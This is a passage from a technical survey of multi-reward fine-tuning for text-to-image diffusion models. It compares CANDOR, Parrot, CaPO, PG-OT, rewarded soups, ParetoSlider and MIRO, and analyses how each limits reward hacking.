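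MSE is the mean squared error in predicting the noise, and $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. Suppose a detailed image has an error of 0.40 without the prompt and 0.36 with it, while a plain image has errors of 0.10 and 0.098. The self-confidence reward is higher for the plain image because its error is lower. $D$ is higher for the detailed image, at 0.11 compared with 0.02, because the prompt reduces its error by a larger proportion. If extra complexity doubled an image's errors both with and without the prompt, $D$ would stay the same.

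This reward ranked the better of two images higher 60% of the time on GenEval prompts and 63% on prompts for written text. That is still a weak signal, but training can average it over many images. *CANDOR* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with each reward, using the same settings:

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | Average file size, text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.626 | 377 KiB |
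| Self-confidence | 0.474 | 0.446 | 203 KiB |
| CANDOR | 0.706 | 0.704 | 418 KiB |

Training with the self-confidence reward made the images much simpler and worse at following prompts, while the contrastive reward avoided both problems. Only the reward differed between the two runs, so this is a cleaner test of contrast during training than the TextNorm experiments. However, the public version of the self-confidence model did not collapse in this way, scoring 0.692 on GenEval and 0.626 on text.

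A random prompt worked about as well as the empty one, ranking the better image higher 62% of the time on GenEval and 61% on text. Random contrasts did harm in TextNorm, probably because the raw rewards contain different amounts of image-only bias. The self-confidence score had a correlation of 0.999 with the generator's score without any prompt, so subtracting nearly any reference removes a large bias. PickScore already separates good images from bad ones fairly well, so there is less bias to remove and the noise from an unrelated prompt matters more.

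This contrast could also be exploited. Both errors come from the network being trained, so it could raise $D$ by getting worse at denoising without a prompt. To check for this, *CANDOR* tested the trained network on images from the original model and found that its errors without a prompt were slightly lower than before training.

The aesthetic score rose from 5.38 to 5.45 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09, although we might expect worse-looking images from the cancellation argument. Removing a direct reward for quality doesn't necessarily reduce quality, especially since this training also used a KL penalty. These are automatic scores for one generator, not human ratings.

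*CANDOR* also continued training generators that had already learned from another reward. For a generator trained on PickScore, this raised PickScore from 23.47 to 23.55 and ImageReward from 1.31 to 1.36. For one trained on GenEval, ImageReward rose from 1.12 to 1.28, but GenEval fell from 0.94 to 0.92.

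## How does Pareto selection train on several rewards without fixed weights?

Pareto selection keeps the rewards separate and compares images on all of them, whereas weighted sums, lowest scores and disagreement penalties reduce the rewards to one number before training. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front, and the generator learns from these.

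### Dominance in a group of five images

Suppose reward 1 rates an image's looks and reward 2 rates how well it matches the prompt. The last image in the table does not match the prompt, and its score for looks is high because of a flaw in reward 1.

| Image | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | none |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | B |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | none |
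| Hacked | 1.5 | 0.0 | none |

Only C drops out, because B beats it on both rewards. The hacked image stays because no other image scores as high on reward 1. Non-dominated sorting then removes this first front (A, B, D and the hacked image) and repeats the comparison on the remaining images to find the next front, continuing until every image has a rank. Here the second front contains only C.

The method needs no weights, and it avoids the scale problem because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying reward 1 by 100 would not change the fronts. The method can also keep balanced images that no weighted sum would rank first. For example, images scoring (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) are all on the front, but whatever the weights, one of the outer two has a higher weighted sum than the middle one.

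But the image with the highest score on any one reward always survives unless another image ties with it, so dominance alone can't remove an exploit of a single reward. An equally weighted sum also fails in this example because it ranks the hacked image first with 1.5, ahead of B with 1.4. A developer could fix this by lowering the weight on reward 1 until B wins, or by ranking images by their lowest score, which puts the hacked image last. Pareto selection offers neither option. If the exploit raised both rewards and the hacked image scored (1.5, 1.0), that image would dominate the other four and be the only one left.

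Adding rewards makes the filter weaker. With two independent rewards and no ties, we can sort 16 images by reward 1, highest first. The $k$-th image survives only if it has the highest reward 2 among the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number of survivors is therefore the harmonic number

$$H_{16} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{16} \approx 3.4.$$

The expected number of images on the front rises to about 6.5 with three independent rewards and to about 9.5 with four. It is higher if the rewards conflict and lower if they tend to agree. An extra reward in a weighted sum can lower the total score of an image that exploits another reward, but in Pareto selection without ties it can only add images to the front, never remove them.

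### Parrot

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this selection to Stable Diffusion 1.5. It trained the generator together with a prompt expander, a language model that adds detail to the user's request. The expander might turn "a cat reading a book" into "a cat reading a book in a beautiful garden".

For each prompt, the expander writes a longer version, and the program puts a token in front of it that names one of four rewards. (A user can later use these tokens to shift the balance between rewards.) The generator then makes a batch of images, all four reward models score them, and the program finds the non-dominated images. Every other image gets a reward of zero. The gradient for the generator is

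$$\nabla J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n(P)} \sum_{i \in P} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_k(x_i, c_k)\, \nabla \log p(x_{i,t-1} \mid c_k, t, x_{i,t}).$$

Here $P$ is the set of non-dominated images, $n(P)$ is their number, and $c_k$ is the expanded prompt with the token for reward $k$. The last factor is the direction that makes denoising step $t$ of image $i$ more probable. The reward $r_k$ determines how strongly training pushes in that direction.

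Selection therefore determines which images contribute to training, but each image's contribution still depends on the size of its score. In a batch for reward 1, the hacked image from the example would get a push of 1.5, more than twice B's 0.7. Parrot has no weights for a developer to set, but its formula adds the rewards' gradients without rescaling them, so the rewards' units partly act as weights, and a reward with larger numbers can have more influence.

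The four rewards are VILA-R, which rates aesthetics; a human-preference model trained on Pick-a-Pic; CLIP score; and a sentiment model that estimates whether a picture evokes positive emotions. Lee and colleagues found that about 20% to 30% of the images in a batch of 256 were non-dominated, and that this share grew slightly during training. If the four rewards were independent, about 17% would be non-dominated, so they seem to conflict somewhat.

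The Parrot paper compares Parrot with training on a weighted sum of rewards in two ways. In the training curves, two weighted sums raised the aesthetic score but lowered the sentiment score, while Parrot raised all four reward scores. The paper's text and figure caption disagree about whether the weighted sums also lowered the human preference score. The second comparison used 1,632 prompts with 32 images each, and tested Parrot against DPOK, an earlier policy-gradient method, trained on an equally weighted sum of the same rewards.

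| System | CLIP score | Aesthetics | Preference | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.232 | 0.576 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.325 |
| DPOK, weighted sum | 0.234 | 0.581 | 0.193 | 0.301 | 0.327 |
| Parrot, generator only | 0.251 | 0.707 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.399 |
| Promptist | 0.145 | 0.678 | 0.276 | 0.252 | 0.338 |
| Parrot, expander only | 0.166 | 0.649 | 0.262 | 0.313 | 0.347 |
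| Parrot, both | 0.167 | 0.740 | 0.341 | 0.313 | 0.390 |

When only the generator was trained, Parrot improved all four scores, while DPOK hardly changed them. The two systems differ in more than how they use the rewards, so Pareto selection may not explain the whole gap. The table has no row for Parrot without the selection step, but Lee and colleagues tested that version on animal prompts and found that it balanced CLIP score and aesthetics less well than the full system. All four scores are also training rewards, so they can't show whether the generator exploited them.

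### What the prompt expander contributes

Training the generator alone gives a higher average score than training it with the expander. The expander raises the aesthetics score by 0.032 and the preference and sentiment scores by less than 0.01, but it lowers the CLIP score by 0.084. The full system's CLIP score is 28% below the original generator's, even though CLIP was one of the training rewards.

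Some of this drop is expected, because the CLIP scores in the table compare each image with the user's original prompt, and adding a garden the user never mentioned weakens the match. Training may also push the expander to drift further, because it scores images against the expanded prompt. An image can match "in a beautiful garden" perfectly and still match the original prompt less closely. However, Promptist scored its images against the original prompt during training and still had a lower CLIP score than Parrot in this comparison.

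To keep the request in view, Parrot uses both prompts when it generates an image. At each denoising step it combines three noise predictions, one for the original prompt $c$, one for the expanded prompt $\hat c$ and one for an empty prompt:

$$\bar\epsilon = w_1\,\epsilon(c) + w_2\,\epsilon(\hat c) + (1 - w_1 - w_2)\,\epsilon(\varnothing).$$

Both $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 5. In the paper's examples, this keeps a shiba inu from shrinking to a small figure in a field of flowers. The CLIP score rises slightly, from 0.162 to 0.167, while the aesthetics score rises from 0.716 to 0.740.

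The human ratings are more favourable. For each of 100 prompts, 20 crowdworkers saw the original prompt and images from five systems, and chose the best image for aesthetics, general preference, prompt match and positive emotion. They chose Parrot's images most often on all four criteria. The prompt match result suggests that CLIP score may exaggerate the harm from added detail.

But the study didn't include the generator trained alone. In the version without expansion, the generator was trained jointly with the expander, which was then switched off, so it received shorter prompts than it had trained on. That version's average score was 0.335, compared with 0.399 for the generator trained alone. The study therefore supports the whole system but doesn't show that the expander improves on training the generator by itself.

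Lee and colleagues also removed one reward at a time and found that each reward helped raise its own score. Training on a single reward tended to lower the other scores. For example, a generator trained only on human preference left out the top hat when prompted for a raccoon wearing one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Parrot can only be as good as the quality measures it uses.

### CaPO: learning from the best and worst fronts

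Parrot doesn't use the images it rejects, although they also contain information. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaPO, a method that uses both good and bad examples. Six of Parrot's researchers worked on CaPO, but its first author is a different Lee. CaPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs by making the preferred item more likely relative to the other. CaPO uses reward models to choose the pairs, so it doesn't need human judgements of the images.

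The original generator makes 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts. CaPO then converts each reward into an estimated win rate against the other images for that prompt:

$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i, c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\big(r(x_i,c) - r(x_j,c)\big).$$

This is a softer version of the win rates described earlier, because narrowly beating an image earns only slightly more than half a point. In the five-image example, the hacked image's reward of 1.5 becomes 0.70, and B's 0.7 becomes 0.47. If the hacked image scored 15 instead, its win rate would rise to just under the limit of 1. This calibration limits the size of a reward's advantage but leaves the fronts unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores.

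CaPO takes its good examples from the upper front, the images that no other image dominates, and its bad examples from the lower front, the images that dominate no others. If an image is on both fronts, CaPO removes it from the good set. In the five-image example, A, C, D and the hacked image dominate nothing, so B is the only good example left.

This step stops CaPO from using an image with the top score on one reward and the bottom score on another as a good example. Parrot lacks this protection, but CaPO can easily lose it too. If the hacked image scored 0.25 instead of 0 on reward 2, it would dominate A and return to the good set. The step also removes images that have extreme trade-offs but aren't hacked, such as D, which matches the prompt best but looks worst.

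For a good image $x^+$ and a bad image $x^-$, the loss is

$$\Big(R_{\text{ca}}(x^+) - R_{\text{ca}}(x^-) - \beta\big[R_\theta(x^+) - R_\theta(x^-)\big]\Big)^2.$$

$R_\theta$ measures how much more accurately the trained generator removes noise from an image than the original generator, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the generator's preference for the good image until it matches the gap in win rates. If B and C form a pair, that gap is only about 0.03, so the pair changes the generator little. In ordinary DPO, widening the preference always lowers the loss, and the related method IPO targets a preference of 1 for every pair.

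With several rewards, $R_{\text{ca}}$ is the equally weighted average of their win rates. This stage therefore does use fixed weights, but they determine only the size of the target, not which images form a pair.

Lee and colleagues trained on MPS for general preference, VQAScore for prompt match, and VILA for aesthetics. The table compares two ways of choosing pairs for the CaPO loss. "Sum" pairs the images with the highest and lowest total win rate, and "fronts" is the method described above. SDXL and SD3-M are versions of Stable Diffusion.

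| Generator | Pairs chosen by | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | no training | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
| SDXL | sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| SDXL | fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |
| SD3-M | no training | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| SD3-M | sum | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
| SD3-M | fronts | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

Selecting from the fronts is better than using the sum on every score, but the sum already gives most of the improvement in MPS on both generators. This is a cleaner test of Pareto selection than Parrot's, because the loss and the rewards stay the same. Weighting noise levels differently in the loss mattered at least as much for aesthetics. It raised the share of comparisons that SDXL won on VILA from 70.8% to 79.2%, while replacing the sum with the fronts raised it from 75.0% to 79.2%.

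Using several rewards made training somewhat less one-sided. SDXL trained with CaPO on VILA alone beat the original SDXL in 83.1% of comparisons on VILA but only 49.6% on VQAScore. Training on all three rewards lowered the VILA win rate to 79.2% and raised the VQAScore win rate to 54.6%. The GenEval score, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for SD3-M. Counting improved most clearly, while object placement hardly changed.

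CaPO's improvement was much smaller in human ratings than in VILA scores. In a study with 200 prompts per comparison and five raters per pair, its images won 54.5% of the time against SDXL, 53.5% against SD3-M, and 52.0% against Diffusion-DPO, a version of SDXL trained on human choices. Even if all 1,000 votes in each comparison were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the last result could be chance. VILA rates only aesthetics, while the raters were also told to consider the prompt, so the two measures are not quite equivalent. Still, the 79.2% win rate on VILA, a training reward, clearly overstates how often people prefer the new images.

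Like the supervised training with TextNorm, CaPO learns only from images that the original generator made, which limits how far it can exploit flaws in the rewards. This also prevents it from exploring better images, and Lee and colleagues suggest extending CaPO to online training.

### Majority votes and two-way selection

Ba and colleagues describe BalancedDPO as combining rewards by majority vote within DPO. If two of three rewards score one image above another, that image wins, however much higher the third reward scores the other. An image that exploits one reward therefore loses the vote unless another reward shares the error. Voting can also produce circular results. If three images score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on the three rewards, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two votes to one.

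POCA, the method for putting readable text into pictures, applies Pareto selection within GRPO. For each prompt, Fan and colleagues generate 16 images, keep those on the upper or lower front, and give the rest an advantage of zero. This is meant to remove images on which the rewards conflict, but such images can easily be on a front. In the five-image example, every image is on at least one front, so POCA would remove nothing.

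The training used CLIP score, HPSv2.1 and an OCR reward. A model trained on their equally weighted sum rendered 72.5% of the English text lines correctly on a standard test. Pareto selection raised this to 73.8%, and adding a schedule that moves from easy to hard prompts raised it to 76.5%. Two-thirds of the improvement over the weighted sum came from the schedule. HPS fell slightly at each step, from 0.2708 to 0.2700 and then 0.2694. In a study with 22 people, the full method did better than the weighted sum on text accuracy, prompt following and appearance, but the reported comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the schedule.

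### A separate target for each prompt

Parrot, CaPO and POCA compare images for the same prompt, but none of them limits how high the scores should go. Ba and colleagues argue that the lack of a suitable limit for each prompt causes reward hacking. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the best achievable score varied widely between prompts. For example, a detailed city scene might reach 0.9 on some reward without exploiting it, while a plain white cup might reach only 0.6. If the generator were trained towards 0.9 on both prompts, it could raise the cup's score above 0.6 only by exploiting the reward.

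Their formal version of this argument is weaker than the intuition. They write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k(x),$$

and treat the constant $C$ as a global target that some prompts can't reach. But $C$ has no effect on the gradient, so changing it doesn't change the training at all. The real difficulty is that this loss keeps rewarding higher scores without any stopping point. The proof also defines a prompt's limit as the highest score among acceptable images. Any image that passes the limit is then unacceptable by definition, so the result doesn't show that a limit estimated from real images would separate good pictures from exploits.

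PG-OT (Pareto-guided optimal transport) gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and PG-OT keeps the reward scores that lie on their Pareto front. During training, PG-OT pulls new images towards the front if they fall behind it. An image that reaches the front no longer contributes to the loss, so training does not push it further.

Optimal transport determines which point on the front each new image should move towards. It matches the images to the points so that the total squared distance between their reward scores is as low as possible. Suppose two new images score (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and the front has points at (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9). Matching the first image to the first point and the second to the second gives a total of 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Swapping the targets gives 1.30, so the program uses the first arrangement. Each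 point on the front has to receive its share of the images, which prevents them all from moving towards the same compromise. In practice, the program may also divide an image's assignment among several points.

The distance calculation brings back the scale problem. For one prompt, Ba and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.09 for one reward, ICT, and 0.0006 for another, HP. The cost formula includes no weights or rescaling, so a typical difference in ICT would add over 20,000 times as much to the squared distance as a typical difference in HP. But HP improved on far more prompts than ICT did, so the formula may not describe everything the training does.

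The fronts also depend on the reward models. If one of the 50 initial images scores highly because of an exploit, it becomes part of the target. Such exploits are less likely before training than after it, which is a reason to fix the front in advance. But the original generator's 50 images may be much worse than those it could produce after training. PG-OT therefore later switches to an online stage, which builds the front from the generator's current images. The targets can then keep rising, but any exploit that reaches the front can grow with them.

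### Removing rewards that go wrong

Ba and colleagues first remove rewards they consider weak to make the online stage safer. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast generator which they ran with four denoising steps, on four rewards: CLIP score, HPS, ICT (which measures how well an image reflects the prompt) and HP (which predicts human preference). On two collections of human choices, CLIP matched the human preference 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. They call ICT and HP strong rewards and the other two weak.

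Both strong rewards and Pick-High, one of the two collections, come from a 2025 paper that shares six authors with this one. The other collection, Pick-a-Pic, is independent, but the reported accuracy combines the two, so we can't tell how the rewards rank on Pick-a-Pic alone. The generator's training prompts also came from Pick-High. The ranking may still be right, but it needs confirmation on data from another group.

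Every 100 training steps, GPT-4o, a vision-language model, checks sample images for signs of reward hacking by comparing them with examples of the damage each reward tends to cause. HPS typically produces oversaturated colours and vertical stripes, while CLIP produces pixelated textures. If GPT-4o finds such damage, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator.

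In the main run, the judge removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. Training then remained stable on ICT and HP, and the online stage began at step 800. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time. Simple statistics were less useful. In one test, HPS caused damage, but the KL divergence of the scores rose sharply for all four rewards, so it couldn't be used to identify which one was responsible.

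The judge's reference examples also show damage from the strong rewards. HP can cause artefacts around edges and oversaturated colours, and ICT can make images too smooth and flat. Strong rewards can therefore still be exploited, even if the damage takes more training to show. The judge, like the veto that Ban and colleagues use, depends on examples of known exploits.

### What PG-OT achieved

Average scores can rise while many images get worse, so Ba and colleagues introduce two measures that compare the trained generator's images one by one with the original generator's. The joint domination rate is the share of images that improve on every reward, and the joint collapse rate is the share that get worse on every reward. If the trained generator were no better than the original and the rewards were independent, we would expect a domination rate of 25% with two rewards, and domination and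 collapse rates of about 6% each with four.

| Training | Domination, ICT and HP | Domination, all four | Collapse, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 23.77% | 8.09% | 9.07% |
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Best-performing weighted sum | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
| Fixed fronts, no rewards removed | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Fixed fronts, weak rewards removed | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
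| Full PG-OT | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

The weighted sum in the table gives ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. It had the highest four-reward domination rate and the lowest collapse rate of the four mixtures tested. PG-OT does better on all three measures, though its collapse rate is only slightly lower. It may still trade some rewards for others, since 83% of its images did not improve on all four. Its image had a higher CLIP score than the original's only 43.6% of the time.

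The intermediate rows suggest that most of the improvement doesn't come from the fronts. With all four rewards, training towards fixed fronts improved every score on only 7.35% of images, little more than chance and about half the figure for the weighted sum. Removing the weak rewards doubled this to 14.89%. The online stage then added 9 points to the domination rate on ICT and HP. No weighted sum was trained on ICT and HP alone, so we don't know how much of PG-OT's advantage comes from dropping the weak rewards.

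Optimal transport may also be important. When the researchers instead trained each reward towards its own limit, the four-reward domination rate was 10.78%. The two-reward rate for this version is 28.25% in one table but 18.15% in another, for what appears to be the same run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. PG-OT also did better than the weighted sum in a second set of runs that used ReFL instead of DRaFT, with domination rates of 31.86% versus 24.50% on two rewards and 13.54% versus 9.24% on four.

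The domination rate can detect an exploit only if at least one reward drops, so detection depends on which rewards are included. In the paper's run on CLIP alone, HPS fell, as described earlier, and HP fell by 4.38%, but ICT rose by 6.16%. A developer who tracked only CLIP and ICT would have seen both scores rise, even though ICT counts as a strong reward. Some of that rise may reflect a better match to the prompt, but the lower preference scores suggest that the pictures became less appealing.

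Human ratings provide better evidence. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts and preferred PG-OT to the weighted sum 79.57% of the time, the basis for the paper's claim of a win rate near 80%. They preferred PG-OT to the original generator slightly less often, 76.34% of the time, so training on the weighted sum may have made the images worse. PG-OT won 61.29% of comparisons against training on HP alone, so a single good preference reward seems to provide much of the benefit. Three rewards not used in training also rose slightly: ImageReward from 1.150 to 1.181, PickScore from 22.74 to 22.82, and the aesthetic predictor from 6.28 to 6.36.

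An earlier version of the paper, *Strong Reward Only*, emphasises the reliability of the reward models. It concludes that training on several rewards "does not inherently prevent reward hacking" and that success depends critically on which rewards are used. The ablations in the later paper fit this conclusion better than the later paper's own argument about global targets, because prompt-specific fronts did poorly across the four rewards until the judge removed HPS and CLIP.

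## Can the balance between rewards be set after training?

Ba and colleagues could drop HPS and CLIP partway through training because GPT-4o was checking sample images along the way. A developer who notices oversaturated colours only after training on a weighted sum has to choose new weights and train again. Some methods avoid this by giving the finished generator a setting for each reward, so a user can turn down a reward that has too much influence.

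### Mixing separately trained copies

One approach is to train a separate copy of the generator on each reward and mix the copies afterwards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tune $N$ copies from the same starting weights, which gives $N$ sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$. The user then chooses shares $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1 and runs a single network with the weights

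$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\,\theta_i.$$

WARM averages reward models in the same way, while rewarded soups average the generators. To try a new balance with rewarded soups, you only have to average the generators again and produce some test images. With a weighted sum of rewards, every balance needs its own training run, so comparing 11 balances between two rewards takes 11 runs instead of 2.

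Averaging weights can work here because the networks are copies of one pretrained generator. They start with the same features in the same places, and fine-tuning usually moves their weights only a little. Over such short distances, the mixed network behaves roughly like an average of the copies' predictions. In general, averaging two good networks can produce a bad one, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Two networks trained from scratch, for example, may store the same feature in different neurons, so averaging them mixes weights that serve different features.

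Rame and colleagues call the property they need linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$, the mixture must score at least as well as the same mixture of the copies' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i).$$

Suppose one copy scores 0.8 for looks and 0.4 for prompt match, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the property holds, an equal mixture of the two scores at least 0.65 for looks and 0.55 for prompt match. The paper proves an approximate version for a simplified case in which the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights. For other cases, it treats the property as a working hypothesis and tests it by experiment.

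For the image experiment, Rame and colleagues generated 10,000 images with a diffusion model of 2.2 billion parameters. They scored the images with two aesthetic rewards: ava, trained on the AVA photographs, and cafe, trained on a mixture of real-life and manga images. For each reward, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned 10% of the parameters in a copy of the model on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher scores. They then mixed the two copies in different proportions. At a given ava score, the mixtures reached a higher cafe score than models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards.

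That advantage may not hold in general. On two summarisation tasks with language models, weighted sums produced a slightly better front on one task and rewarded soups did on the other. In a test with simulated walking robots, training on an equal sum of the rewards slightly beat the mixtures.

The two aesthetic rewards also overlap. Training on ava alone raised the cafe score too, though the copy trained on cafe did poorly on ava. Averaging the two copies with a 10% or 20% share for cafe gave a higher ava score than the ava copy alone. This could be because both rewards favour similar images, or because averaging may cancel some of the noise from fine-tuning. In either case, the setting doesn't control two separate qualities, because a user who turns ava down in favour of cafe is still asking for much of what ava rewards.

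The experiment is a mild test of reward hacking because both copies learned only from the original generator's images, as generators trained with CaPO do. Online training can move a generator much further from its starting point, and mixing may work less well when the copies' weights are far apart.

### One generator with adjustable rewards

Parrot's reward tokens are an early way to control the balance between rewards within a single generator. The trained model receives all four tokens by default, but a user can leave some out. Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of common animals. Using only the prompt-match token gave higher CLIP scores, using only the aesthetics token gave higher aesthetic scores, and using both balanced the two.

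This control is coarse, because a token is either present or absent. Four tokens allow 15 combinations, but none of them lets a user slightly reduce the emphasis on one reward. Training also used only one token at a time, so it didn't cover the combinations that people use afterwards.

*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) replaces the tokens with a list of numbers $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_M$, one for each reward. The numbers are at least 0 and add up to 1. For each training prompt, the program draws a random setting of these numbers and generates a group of images at that setting. Random draws would almost never land exactly on an extreme such as (1, 0), so the program also picks extremes with a fixed probability. Every reward model scores every image, and the program standardises each reward separately within the group.

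The update uses DiffusionNFT, the method that gave GARDO its stronger results. It converts an image's standardised score $A_m$ on reward $m$ into a number

$$\rho_m = 0.5 + 0.1\,A_m,$$

with $A_m$ limited to the range from −5 to 5. A value above 0.5 trains the generator towards the image, and a value below 0.5 trains it away. The program computes a loss $\mathcal{L}_m$ for each reward from $\rho_m$ and adds the losses using the current setting:

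$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \omega_m\,\mathcal{L}_m + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The last term is a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 in the text-to-image runs. Suppose an image scores 1 for photorealism and −1.5 for looking like a sketch, which gives $\rho$ values of 0.6 and 0.35. With the setting at (0.8, 0.2), their weighted average is 0.55, so the generator learns to make such images more often at that setting. With (0.2, 0.8), the average is 0.40, so the generator learns to avoid them there.

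The important step in Golan and colleagues' method is normalising the rewards before combining them. They emphasise combining the losses instead of the rewards, but each loss is a linear function of $\rho_m$, so adding the losses has the same effect as averaging the $\rho$ values. The limit of 5 doesn't change this, because standardised scores can't exceed about 4.8 in a group of 24 images, the largest the method uses. The update therefore adds standardised scores, much as GDPO does, with weights that vary from prompt to prompt.

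The main text-to-image test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The photorealism reward was PickScore, with a request for a photorealistic snapshot added to the prompt. The sketch reward combined a style classifier with measurements of edges and line thickness. Golan and colleagues also applied the method to image editing with FluxKontext and to video with LTX-2. Training leaves the original weights frozen and changes only small add-on matrices and the networks that feed the setting into the generator. Supplying the setting as extra text tokens instead, which is close to Parrot's approach, gave weaker control.

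The paper compares methods by hypervolume, the area that a method's points cover when both scores run from 0 to 1. For example, points at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) cover an area of 0.75. For the table, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL rated how much each image looked like a sketch, and CLIP score measured photorealism.

| Method | Settings tested | Settings on the front | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
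| ParetoSlider | 5 | 5 | 0.870 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 3 | 2 | 0.827 |
| Flow-Multi, one model trained by Pareto selection | 1 | 1 | 0.683 |
| Separate models with fixed weights | 5 | 2 | 0.435 |

ParetoSlider covers twice the area of the five separately trained models. This is surprising, because we would expect a model trained for one balance to do at least as well there as a model that must learn them all. Golan and colleagues report that the separate models tended to collapse towards the dominant reward, even though they had the same starting checkpoint, training settings and number of epochs as ParetoSlider. The separate models added the rewards before normalising, but this may not explain the collapse, because ParetoSlider still reached a similar front when trained that way, though with less even steps between balances. The separate models may just have needed different training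 settings.

Prompt rewriting, where a language model rewrites the prompt to request a photograph, a sketch or a blend, is a more useful comparison. It comes within 0.043 of ParetoSlider with only three settings. A user who wants a sketch can ask for one, so a slider is more valuable for qualities that are hard to put into a prompt. In image editing, where following the instruction conflicts with preserving the source picture, ParetoSlider scored 0.574, while simply varying the strength of the text guidance scored 0.561.

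The single point in the Flow-Multi row covers 0.683, so it must reach at least 0.683 on both scales. A picture can hardly be both a convincing photograph and a convincing sketch, so CLIP score may depend mostly on the picture's subject and less on its photographic look.

Golan and colleagues compare their method with rewarded soups only on the storage needed to keep one model per reward, so we don't know which gives better images. That storage is modest when training changes only a small set of added weights, as it does in ParetoSlider.

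### Learning reward levels during pretraining

*MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2025) introduces the rewards much earlier, when the generator first learns from captioned images. Seven reward models score 16 million training images: the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore, VQAScore, a CLIP score, and SciScore, which rates scientific accuracy. The generator receives each image's scores along with its caption, so it learns what highly rated and poorly rated images look like. A user can later ask for a particular level of each reward.

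To put the rewards on a common scale, the program sorts the scores from each model into bins with equal numbers of images. A target of 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore asks, roughly, for an image that outscores 62% of the training images. At each step of making an image, the generator predicts one direction for a high target $s^{+}$ and another for a low target $s^{-}$, and combines them:

$$\hat v = (1+g)\,v(x_t, c, s^{+}) - g\,v(x_t, c, s^{-}).$$

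By default, $s^{+}$ specifies the top level for every reward and $s^{-}$ specifies the bottom. The constant $g$ sets how strongly the program exaggerates the difference.

The table compares generators with 0.36 billion parameters. Of the four scores, only GenEval was not used as a reward. "Mixed" means that half the captions came from a vision-language model.

| Generator | Captions | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
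|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward inputs | real | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 | 0.212 |
| Aesthetic input only | real | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 | 0.209 |
| MIRO | real | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 | 0.220 |
| MIRO without the aesthetic input | real | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 | 0.217 |
| No reward inputs | mixed | 57 | 4.96 | 0.52 | 0.211 |
| MIRO | mixed | 68 | 6.28 | 1.11 | 0.220 |
| MIRO, aesthetic target 0.625 | mixed | 75 | 5.24 | 1.18 | 0.220 |

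The generator with only the aesthetic input gets the highest aesthetic score but follows prompts far worse than a generator with no reward inputs. Using all seven rewards keeps most of the aesthetic gain and improves prompt-following too. MIRO also matches the ordinary generator's final aesthetic score in about a nineteenth of the training.

Developers can add the reward inputs to an existing generator instead of training one from scratch. Dufour and colleagues also took an ordinary generator after 450,000 training steps and trained it with the reward inputs for 50,000 more. It reached 56 on GenEval and 6.22 for aesthetics, close to the full method, but its ImageReward score was lower at 0.88. *MIRO*'s gains seem to depend on the data. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), from an overlapping team, applied the method to a generator trained only on ImageNet.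 ImageReward rose by 0.41, compared with 0.54 in the original experiment with real captions.

This kind of training gives some protection against hacking because the generator imitates existing images that scored highly and never searches for new ways to raise a score. It therefore cannot discover exploits that are absent from the data. But it does learn whatever the reward models overrate in existing images, and the guidance formula exaggerates it. Setting the guidance too high led to oversaturated pictures. Dufour and colleagues also prove that the method preserves the diversity of the training data, but only across all reward levels combined. A user who always asks for the top level sees only part of that diversity.

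### Turning down an exploited reward

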